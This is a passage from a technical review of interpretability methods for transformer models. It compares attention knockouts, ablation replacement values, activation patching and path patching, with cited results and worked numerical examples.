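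That is a graded response, but it is weak evidence about the attention edges themselves, because the same intervention also strengthened attention to the evidence and changed how the model's linear-attention layers stored the user's claim. The outcome was also a count of answers, which can fall steeply at one setting just because many answers were close to flipping.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, ran a cleaner sweep on Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text by removing noise in many steps. They lowered the scores of whichever tokens drew the most attention, from no change to a full mask, and also applied graded changes to the tokens' value vectors. The match between image and text stayed flat at every strength. But fully masking these tokens changed the images about six times as much as masking random tokens did, so the match stayed flat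 partly because the measure doesn't capture some changes to the images.

Neither study was designed to trace information. Knockout studies that are, such as Floro and Benedetto's, generally set attention scores straight to minus infinity. A graded version would lower the attention mass on one route in equal steps and record the logit difference and each later head's contribution to it at every step. A head whose contribution rises steadily from the first step would fit the dose account, and one whose contribution stays flat and then jumps would contradict it.

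Graded interventions still can't replace blocking both routes together. If a second route already supplies all the information needed for the answer, and nothing downstream responds to the loss of the first, weakening the first route will have no measured effect at any strength. The experimenter would have to repeat the graded intervention with the second route blocked.

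## Does the altered model still tell us about the intact one?

Joint cuts reveal routes that single cuts miss, but they take the model further from the conditions it was trained in. When a head can't read the subject, later layers may receive a vector that no ordinary text would produce, and the model may answer wrongly for that reason alone.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm that ablating a component can do. Deletion is the loss of the information about this particular input that the component's value carried to later layers, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or can conflict with everything else the model has computed.

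Masking attention removes the blocked tokens' content from what a head reads and amplifies the rest. The head still outputs a weighted average of actual value vectors, so the change is milder than replacing activations with zeros, but its queries and keys might never produce those weights without the mask.

### What else a block removes

Even if every internal state stayed natural, a knockout couldn't show what an edge carried. Blocking the edge to "Music" removes what its value vector held about the company, along with any signal about where the subject stands in the sentence. It also removes anything the head normally adds by reading there that doesn't depend on the word. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the input. Only the deviation can carry information about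 which company the prompt names. The starting marker in the robot model π0.5 seemed to supply mostly the average.

Other interventions separate some of these effects. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment that spread every head's attention evenly over the tokens, so each head still received information from every position but could no longer weight some more than others. Giving each head its average attention pattern led to the same result, so the even spread is less likely to have been the cause.

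### What to put in place of the missing value

Li and Janson compared several replacement values on the name task in GPT-2 small. They removed one attention head or MLP at a time and measured the damage as how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. The last column gives the damage from the optimised constant as a percentage of the damage from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | What it removes | Optimised constant's damage, relative to this |
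|---|---|---|
| zero | the average and the input-dependent part | 11.1% |
| value from a random prompt of the same kind | the input-dependent part, replaced by another prompt's | 17.7% |
| mean over prompts | the input-dependent part | 33.0% |
| value from the same sentence with other names | mainly information about the names | 88.9% |
| optimised constant | the input-dependent part | 100% |

The optimised constant is the fixed value that does the least damage on average:

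$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(X;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. There is no formula for the solution, so researchers start with $a$ at the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps.

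Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. They therefore attribute any damage beyond that minimum to spoofing. By that measure, about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the inserted zero rather than the missing information.

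The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. Li and Janson tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, replacing everything outside it. With optimised constants, the circuit looked close to the best possible, since replacing everything outside the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less damage. It looked quite poor with the other replacements, where Li and Janson found smaller circuits that brought the damage down by 84 to 85 per cent.

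One of their experiments comes close to an attention knockout. They fixed the attention output at the final position to a fitted constant in every layer above a cutoff, so that nothing more could arrive from earlier tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction loss fell below 0.01 when the cutoff was at about layer 35 of 48. Above that layer, the prediction evidently depends very little on further information from other tokens.

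The optimised constant is chosen to make predictions accurate, so it may be a vector that the model never produces. If most prompts in a task share an answer, the constant could even supply that answer.

The gap between zero and the mean may also be smaller in newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy drops from the two replacements across grammatical tasks. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, which makes the two replacements nearly the same. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more damage from zeros than from means for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics, but the difference was smaller than the variation between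 samples.

The grammar study also shows how much of the damage can be general rather than specific to the units chosen. Setting the selected 1 per cent of units to their means lowered performance by 7.88 per cent on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent.

### When an unnatural state does harm

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked whether common interventions leave a model in states it would not reach naturally. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of input, rebuilding a state from learned features, and swapping a learned part of the state between two runs. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. They did not test attention masks, so the concern extends to knockouts only by analogy.

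A difference is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. If the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the output can't change. The danger comes from hidden pathways, which are units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention.

Grant and colleagues show this in a tiny network that assigns class A to any state with a positive score. Natural class-A states score 0.25 or 0.5, and class-B states score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B state raised its score to 0.5, so the network assigned it to class A as intended. But the whole score came from a unit that no natural input activates.

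The same network shows a problem with mean ablation, which *Beyond Importance* (2026) calls the standard way to "remove without distributional shock". The network's two natural class-A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, and the network puts it in class B.

An unnatural state can also leave the output unchanged on the test prompts but change it in other contexts. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts. They also stress that the harm from an unnatural state depends on the claim being made. Such a state doesn't affect the claim that blocking an edge lowered accuracy, but it can undermine the claim that the intact model uses that edge to carry information about the subject.

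Discarding the runs whose internal states moved furthest from natural ones can fail to remove misleading results, as Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. In four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the interventions that depended on the pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the others. Two distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance.

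Liu and Chen got better results with a test on later layers. They restricted each later neuron to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

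In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of trained intervention on a grammar task. Knockouts probably activate hidden pathways less often than trained interventions do, because a mask is not optimised to produce a desired answer. Experimenters could apply the range test after a knockout, since it needs only ordinary prompts.

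### Leaving the first token readable

Another approach is to make the cut gentler. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the right answer above a chosen wrong one on 92 to 97 per cent of affirmative prompts, but only 45 to 58 per cent of negated ones. The researchers suspected that late attention heads promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not".

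When the final position could attend only to itself and the first token, from a chosen layer to the top, accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64 and 69 per cent. In Mistral-7B it rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is an attention knockout of every token except the first. They leave the first token unblocked because it is usually an attention sink, so a blocked head should behave like an idle one. This is a sensible precaution, since *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that removing the starting marker can seriously degrade models that rely on it.

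As evidence that the model stays near normal operation, Zhou and colleagues report that the final position already gives 64 to 80 per cent of its attention to these two tokens. In a head with that average split, blocking the rest would raise their weights by only 26 to 56 per cent. But the heads that matter most may be far from the average. A head that is fetching information may give the two tokens only 5 per cent of its attention, in which case the block multiplies their weights by 20. The block also removes other tokens that can act as sinks, such as the punctuation marks mentioned in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the block changed the model's internal states.

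The behavioural evidence is better. At the layer where accuracy on negated prompts peaked, accuracy on affirmative prompts was close to normal. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B applied the block in a sliding window of layers. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and hardly changed when it was much later. General damage would not easily explain why similar blocks a few layers apart have opposite effects. The model evidently still works under the block, though it may not be in a natural state.

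The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues report the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts used to measure it. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the intervention removes a push towards "frog" or adds a push away from it. The model might still answer affirmative prompts correctly despite an added push, because the right answer starts with a large lead.

### Counting repairs and damage

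A repaired answer is harder to attribute to general damage than a lost one, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a cut scrambles a share $q$ of the answers, replacing each with a random choice among $K$ options. It repairs a share $w$ of the wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones:

$$w = \frac{q}{K}, \qquad b = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \frac{w}{b} = \frac{1}{K-1}$$

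With four options, scrambling breaks right answers at three times the rate at which it repairs wrong ones.

*Back to the Question* applies this kind of accounting to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five irrelevant images in the prompt. The extra images made the model fail on 2,323 questions it could otherwise answer, while 4,118 answers stayed right. An answer counted as right only if the model chose it for every tested ordering of the options.

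| Attention blocked in layers 9 to 17 | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| from all text after the images to the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| from every other token to the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| from the final position to the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |
| from every image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

The first cut corrected about 1,090 wrong answers and made about 210 right ones wrong, which is very different from what scrambling would do. Moving the cut to layers 18 to 27 reduced the corrections to 7 per cent, so the effect depends on which layers are cut.

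The last row is a mask that other researchers proposed for keeping images separate. It also stops the relevant image from reading earlier tokens, and stops every image from reading the opening text, which contains the attention sink. The 57 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the model needs to exchange information between images. A mask that let images read the opening text would be a fairer test.

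Counting only the repaired answers can be misleading. On BLINK, one of the five test sets, this destructive mask repaired 53 per cent of the wrong answers but also broke 46 per cent of the right ones. The first cut repaired 49 per cent and broke 5 per cent. We should expect almost any disturbance to repair some answers, because many of these questions were presumably close calls that the model got wrong because of the extra images.

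A repair also doesn't show what the blocked edges carried. Replacing the irrelevant images with black rectangles removed their content but kept the number and positions of the tokens. Five irrelevant real images lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on CLEVR, a test of comparing object sizes, and by 5.2 points on MIMIC, a counting test. Black images lowered it by 1.7 and 4.0 points. Content therefore explains most of the loss on CLEVR but only about a quarter on MIMIC, yet the first cut repaired almost the same share of errors on both (44 and 45 per cent).

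If no other token can attend to the irrelevant images in any of the 28 layers, their content cannot reach the answer. Blocking this attention corrected only 76 per cent of the errors, although the model had answered all of these questions correctly without the irrelevant images. The masked input still differs from the input without those images because it keeps the markers between images and the shift in the positions of later tokens.

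*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) accounts for removed heads in the same way. Three models often accepted a false number in the prompt, for example when asked to describe four waterlilies in an image that showed three. Mean ablation of three or ten heads, depending on the model, raised the share of responses with the true number from 31–46 per cent to 71–78 per cent. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it only to 34–49 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions changed by between −0.9 and +4.4 points.

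Suppressing attention to a harmful token doesn't always help, though. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), misspelt words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, and suppressing attention to them lowered it further. This is probably because a misspelt word still carries some of its meaning, and the model had nothing to replace it with.

A repaired answer may also come through a pathway that the intact model never uses, like those Liu and Chen planted. When the images are irrelevant, an experimenter can check for this by asking the same question without them and comparing how much the later layers contribute to the answer in the two runs.

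## How do its results compare with activation patching?

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real run on another prompt. This reduces the risk of unnatural states, although a mixture of two runs can still be unnatural. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (which a model completes with "Rome") and "The Louvre is in" (which it completes with "Paris"). Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, even when both are ordinary sentences.

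Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching, denoising and noising. In denoising, the experimenter saves the model's internal states from a run on the clean prompt, then runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one state with its saved clean value. Later layers compute from the new value as usual. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the clean state was sufficient to restore the answer. In noising, the experimenter puts a corrupted state into the clean run. If "Rome" disappears, the clean state was necessary to maintain it.

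The usual score is the share of the gap between the two runs that denoising closes. With LD for the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 2, then $R$ is 0.75. $R$ can be below 0 or above 1, because a patch can push the result below the corrupted run's value or above the clean run's.

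Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. It needs no second sentence. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one clean state $h$, at one position and layer. With $P$ for the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run and $P_*$ for its probability under noise, they measured

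$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only up to 1.6. Restoring states at the final position in the last layers also regained probability, as expected so close to the output, and attention outputs mattered more than MLP outputs there.

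Causal tracing locates the information at one position and, in later layers, at another. Working with the same model, Geva and colleagues block attention between the two positions to test whether the information moves through that connection.

### What the second prompt adds

A knockout removes everything an edge carries, whereas patching from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts. A head that promotes city names in general does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

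The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment traces. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro". The choice also limits the conclusion, because when a clean state restores "Rome", the rest of the computation still comes from the corrupted prompt, including the information that the next word should be a location.

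Knockout has no such control over what it removes, but it needs only one prompt, which helps when a matching prompt is hard to write or its tokens don't line up with the original. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, could block one sentence of a long mathematical solution without finding a parallel solution to a different problem.

Like noising, a knockout breaks a working run, so it tests whether the blocked attention is necessary. To test whether a proposed route is sufficient, researchers must block everything else, as Kim and colleagues did with their video models.

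### When either edge is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose position A sends a signal $x$ and position B sends a signal $y$ to the final position through separate heads. Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and blocking an edge also sets its signal to 0. If either signal is enough for the answer, the output could be $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the answer needs both signals, the output could be $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$.

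| Intervention | Either edge is enough | Both edges are needed |
|---|---|---|
| knockout of one edge | answer survives | answer lost |
| knockout of both edges | answer lost | answer lost |
| noising one edge | answer survives | answer lost |
| denoising one edge | answer restored | answer not restored |
| denoising both edges | answer restored | answer restored |

Knockout and noising agree throughout. Testing one edge at a time, they find both edges when the answer needs both and neither when one is enough. Denoising does the opposite. (In discussing the either-or case, Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" where their argument requires "noising".)

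*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to larger circuits and adds a third kind of connection, in which the effects sum. Both directions recover this kind. The paper also notes that most automatic circuit-finding methods rely on noising, so they can't fully recover either-or connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had already shown the problem in a one-layer toy transformer whose two heads feed an either-or connection, where none of the three methods tested found both heads.

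Denoising can also miss earlier components when several work in sequence. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already includes the results of the earlier steps. A late state that fully restores the answer when patched may therefore be the last of many steps, and the patch alone doesn't show where the information came from.

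### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. As with the two soldiers and the prisoner, either throw would have been enough, so the bottle still breaks if only one is removed.

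In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and writes that removing components one at a time would find the main component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, as it usually does. If it compensated fully, removing either component alone would have no effect, and the method would miss both.

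Denoising finds both throws in either case, because the corrupted run has no rocks and adding either one breaks the bottle. For the same reason, denoising can't show which rock originally broke the bottle, and a component that restores the answer may be one the intact model doesn't use. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and adding its activity where it isn't.

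He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He added that parallel causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Gandikota and colleagues' vision-language model would be an example of simultaneous overdetermination if its final position normally uses both copies of the letter.

Mueller's second warning is that if A causes B and B causes C, A doesn't necessarily cause C. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks, which saves his life. The boulder made him duck, but it didn't save him. Similarly, if an answer gets worse when the question can't read the image, and also when the final position can't read the question, that doesn't prove that information about the image travelled through the question. Patching the question's states from a run on another image, as Salazar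 and colleagues did, is a better test.

### Both methods on the same model

Knockout and activation patching should agree when information has only one route. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers on nested brackets. With two layers and one head per layer, these networks have little room for a backup route. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Blocking the second layer's attention from the closing position to that bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random edge lowered it by 0.014. Denoising the closing position restored nothing when applied before the second layer's attention and everything when applied after it.

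*Deneb-Vritra* (November 2026) gives the fullest direct comparison of the two methods. It studies Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of options, and scores the options in a single pass. Each option has a marker, a name and a description, and Laya computes the option's score from the marker. Unlike most models in the knockout literature, Laya lets tokens attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

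The researchers moved each name onto the next option's description, so "billing" might be paired with a description of technical faults. They counted how often the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya took this shortcut on 66.9 per cent of 320 questions.

Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut the shortcut rate to 16.2 per cent. With the names in their proper places, accuracy hardly changed (90.3 per cent before, 90.0 after). Blocking attention from the marker to the description in the same layers raised the shortcut rate to 86.2 per cent. Blocking any of six other kinds of edge, including those from the marker to the question and to the text, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

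For the patching, the clean input had the original names and the corrupted input had the moved names. The table shows how much of the right option's lead over its best competitor returned when the researchers copied clean states into the corrupted run after a given layer. They had used two sets of options (A) to choose which heads to study and held back two others (B).

| Clean states copied | Layer 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
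|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| markers, A | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| markers, B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| names, A | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| names, B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Patching in clean activations at the markers has almost no effect before layer 13, because the markers still attend to the corrupted names in later layers. From layer 16, it restores most of the lead. Patching in clean names works until about the same depth, after which the markers have already attended to the corrupted ones. These results match the knockout well. The gradual decline up to layer 20 also fits the result for layers 16 to 19, where the same knockout left a shortcut of 15.0 per cent.

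Each method also shows something the other doesn't. Patching would give similar results whether the name reached the marker directly or through the description, but blocking descriptions from reading names in all 28 layers didn't reduce the shortcut, which rules out the second route. Knockout shows that the marker has to read the name, but only patching shows that, by about layer 20, the marker's state holds everything the decision needs from the name.

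Blocking edges also worked much better than removing heads. No single head affected the shortcut by more than 8.8 points. Removing the 80 most important heads lowered the shortcut on the held-back sets from 75.0 to 29.4 per cent, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy to 41.9 per cent. Blocking edges lowered the shortcut to 19.4 per cent on those sets without changing ordinary accuracy. One would expect this if many of the heads also do other work, because removing a head stops that work too.

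*Deneb-Vritra* also compares both interventions with attention mass. Across 13 overlapping windows, the attention that markers paid to their names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking those edges. Across 448 heads, it had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of removing the head. This difference may not be due to scale alone, because the intervention also changes. Removing a head removes everything it does, and the head with the second-largest effect paid almost no attention to the names. Blocking only the name edge in each head would be a fairer test of whether attention mass predicts a head's role.

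*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), on how models learn causal direction from data, seems to contradict even the correlation by layer, but the timing of its interventions may explain the result. In one of its models, attention to a record of observations was highest in layer 7 (0.56 of the total) and low in layers 2 and 3 (about 0.07). Yet transplanting internal states worked in the early and middle layers and had no effect at layer 7. The paper concludes that attention doesn't track influence. But if the transplants replaced the record's states after each layer, the results match the bottom rows of the table, because layer 7 attends to the record most and only replacements made before it can change what it reads.

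A second version of Laya shows how a single knockout can mislead. Its training data had included names attached to the wrong descriptions, and it took the shortcut only 11.2 per cent of the time. Blocking the name edges lowered that to 4.7 per cent, so the connection looks minor. Blocking the description edges instead raised it to 55.9 per cent. The markers were still taking information from the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed it.

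The agreement between methods in this study is strong evidence, but only for this one model. All the questions are synthetic, with labels from language models, and the inputs average only about 101 tokens. The researchers patched names only for the 86 per cent of options whose old and new names have the same number of tokens. Nine of their 12 advance predictions failed, including the guess that markers read names in the first eight layers. The layout of the input had suggested that guess, which is a reason to run the experiments.

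### A layer that restores the answer but is barely missed

An informal experiment by a newcomer to the field shows a sharper disagreement. The prompt gave Qwen1.5-1.8B a list of four fruits, then repeated three of them, and the model had to name the missing one. Changing one fruit in the second list changed the answer from "Mango" to "Orange". The logit difference between the two answers was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

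Copying the clean attention output of layer 12 into the corrupted run closed 79.9 per cent of the gap between the runs. But zeroing all 16 of that layer's heads in the clean run left 92.6 per cent of the logit difference intact. The experimenter concluded that the layer is redundant on the clean prompt because other routes have the same effect.

Most of this may have a simpler explanation. Zeroing the layer lowered the logit difference by only 0.7 on the clean prompt, but on the corrupted prompt it moved the difference from −10.72 to 0.08, a change of 10.8. Replacing the layer's corrupted output with its clean one therefore removes a strong push towards "Orange" and adds a small push towards "Mango". If these two effects simply added up, the patch would move the difference by 11.5 logits. It moved it by 16.0, which leaves only 4.5 to be explained by redundancy or some other interaction.

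*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in an idealised model that this kind of disagreement is possible. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its signal differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on its signal on one prompt, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. The paper's example is redundancy, where patching any one of several components can flip the answer but none of them is necessary. The fruit experiment suggests that a single component can also cause a disagreement by behaving differently on the two prompts. Removing layer 12 from the clean run together with each of the other layers in turn would help distinguish these explanations.

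### How the corruption and the measure change the result

The settings used in activation patching can change its results as much as the width of the window can in knockout. Zhang and Nanda repeated the causal tracing of MLPs in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts. Adding noise to the subject gave a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another of the same kind, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, gave a peak a fifth to a half as high.

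They suspect that noise disturbs the network in ways no real prompt would. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers replaced one name with the other, these heads attended just as clearly to the new right answer. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the name movers closed all of the gap after the name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise can also give the weaker peak, as it did on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

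Patching results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name in such sentences, patching found at most one of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, nearly every variant of patching found all three.

Measuring probability can hide heads that work against the right answer. After a swap of names, the original answer had an average probability of just 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. One of the two negative name movers went undetected as a result, while the logit difference revealed both. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will weaken that preference and look like a partial recovery. In the fruit experiment, zeroing layer 12's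 attention in the corrupted run closes 54 per cent of the gap by the usual formula, although it adds no information from the clean prompt.

Patching a window of layers raises the same difficulty as knocking out attention across a window. Using noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda found that patching 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers together gave peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or the wider patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

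### Does a patching effect carry over?

Patching one component at a time also leaves some interactions untested. Suppose head A feeds head B. If an experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output from the new input, while patching B leaves A as it was. Neither experiment measures how much a change in B would matter once A has changed.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much single patches can miss. Suppose B's output depends linearly on A's, and the result is a cubic function of the two outputs, with ten coefficients. Single patches leave three combinations of those coefficients undetermined, however many values the experimenter tries. With five components, they leave 40 combinations of 56 coefficients undetermined. Real networks don't fit these assumptions exactly, and in 185 runs across three models, single patches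 always detected at least some of such an interaction. In 171 of those runs, however, the interaction predicted from the connection showed up over ten times more strongly, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places at once.

Kadu and colleagues then tested the name task directly by changing one of the heads that influence the name movers and comparing a name mover's effect before and after. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts met the size criteria fixed in advance. For this pair of heads, the effect measured by patching one does seem to hold when the other is changed. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

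## When does path patching answer the question better?

Patching an attention head changes the input of every later component, so the result mixes all the routes by which the head can affect the answer. In path patching, the experimenter separates these routes by copying the head's output from a run on another prompt and passing the copy only to chosen later components.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method while tracing the name task in GPT-2 small. It needs two prompts, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a version with three unrelated names. It also needs a sender, the head whose output changes, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream just before the logits. The procedure takes four runs:

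1. Run the model on the other prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save those too.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the other prompt, holding every other head at its original output. Record the values this produces at the receivers.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receivers to the recorded values. Everything after them recomputes as usual.

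The difference between the second and fourth runs measures the connection from sender to receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To map a circuit, researchers usually start with the logits as the receiver, then use the heads with the largest effects as the receivers for the next round. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also follows this procedure.

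### Holding the other heads still

A backup head can't respond in the third run because its output is fixed. This removes much, but not all, of the self-repair that makes ablation results hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute in that run. In the earlier example, a head adds 2 logits and an MLP neuron subtracts 70 per cent of them. If the copied output adds nothing, their procedure measures a drop of 0.6. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a connection with all the components in between held fixed, which gives the full drop of 2. Components after the receiver are also recomputed in the fourth run, so if the receiver is a name mover, later heads can still compensate for its changed output.

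Holding heads fixed also has a drawback, because it leaves out any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that holds nothing fixed, so it counts these routes, but its scores can't show that two heads communicate directly.

The outputs of the fixed heads also still reflect the signal that was removed, so the result describes a connection in the intact model and doesn't predict what the model would do without it. The measured effect can depend on the values the experimenter chooses for everything else. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) checks for this by measuring each path's effect in 3,001 contexts, most of which set a random selection of the other 127 neurons in a layer to baseline values.

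### One direct route and one relayed route

A small network shows how the methods differ. Token A carries a signal worth 1 in the original prompt and 0 in the other. Token B carries a copy of A's signal plus its own content, worth 2 in both prompts. At the last position, one head reads A and adds twice A's signal to the right answer's lead. Another head reads B's copied signal and its own content, and adds both. A later head subtracts half of the total.

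In the original prompt, the two reading heads add 2 and 3 to the right answer's lead and the later head subtracts 2.5, leaving a lead of 2.5. We assume that a blocked head attends instead to a token whose value is zero.

| Intervention | Does the later head respond? | Drop in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| block the last position from A | yes | 1.0 |
| block B from A | yes | 0.5 |
| block the last position from B | yes | 1.5 |
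| swap only the value that the last position reads at A | yes | 1.0 |
| swap only the value that the last position reads at B | yes | 0.5 |
| patch the path from A to the last position to the output | no | 2.0 |
| patch the path from A through B to the last position to the output | no | 1.0 |
| patch A itself, so that every route changes | yes | 1.5 |

Blocking the last position from B causes the largest drop of the three knockouts, but two thirds of that drop comes from B's own content, so someone tracing the signal from A would overestimate the relayed route. The two path effects are in the right order, since the direct route carries twice as much as the relayed one, but they add up to 3, twice the effect of changing A itself. The difference comes from two other paths through the later head, which raise the lead by 1 and 0.5.

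The path results apply when the experimenter holds the later head fixed all the way to the output. If the head that reads B were the receiver in Wang and colleagues' procedure, the later head would respond in the fourth run, and the drop for the relayed route would be only 0.5.

### Testing a whole explanation

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of components to any set of complete paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Its output is

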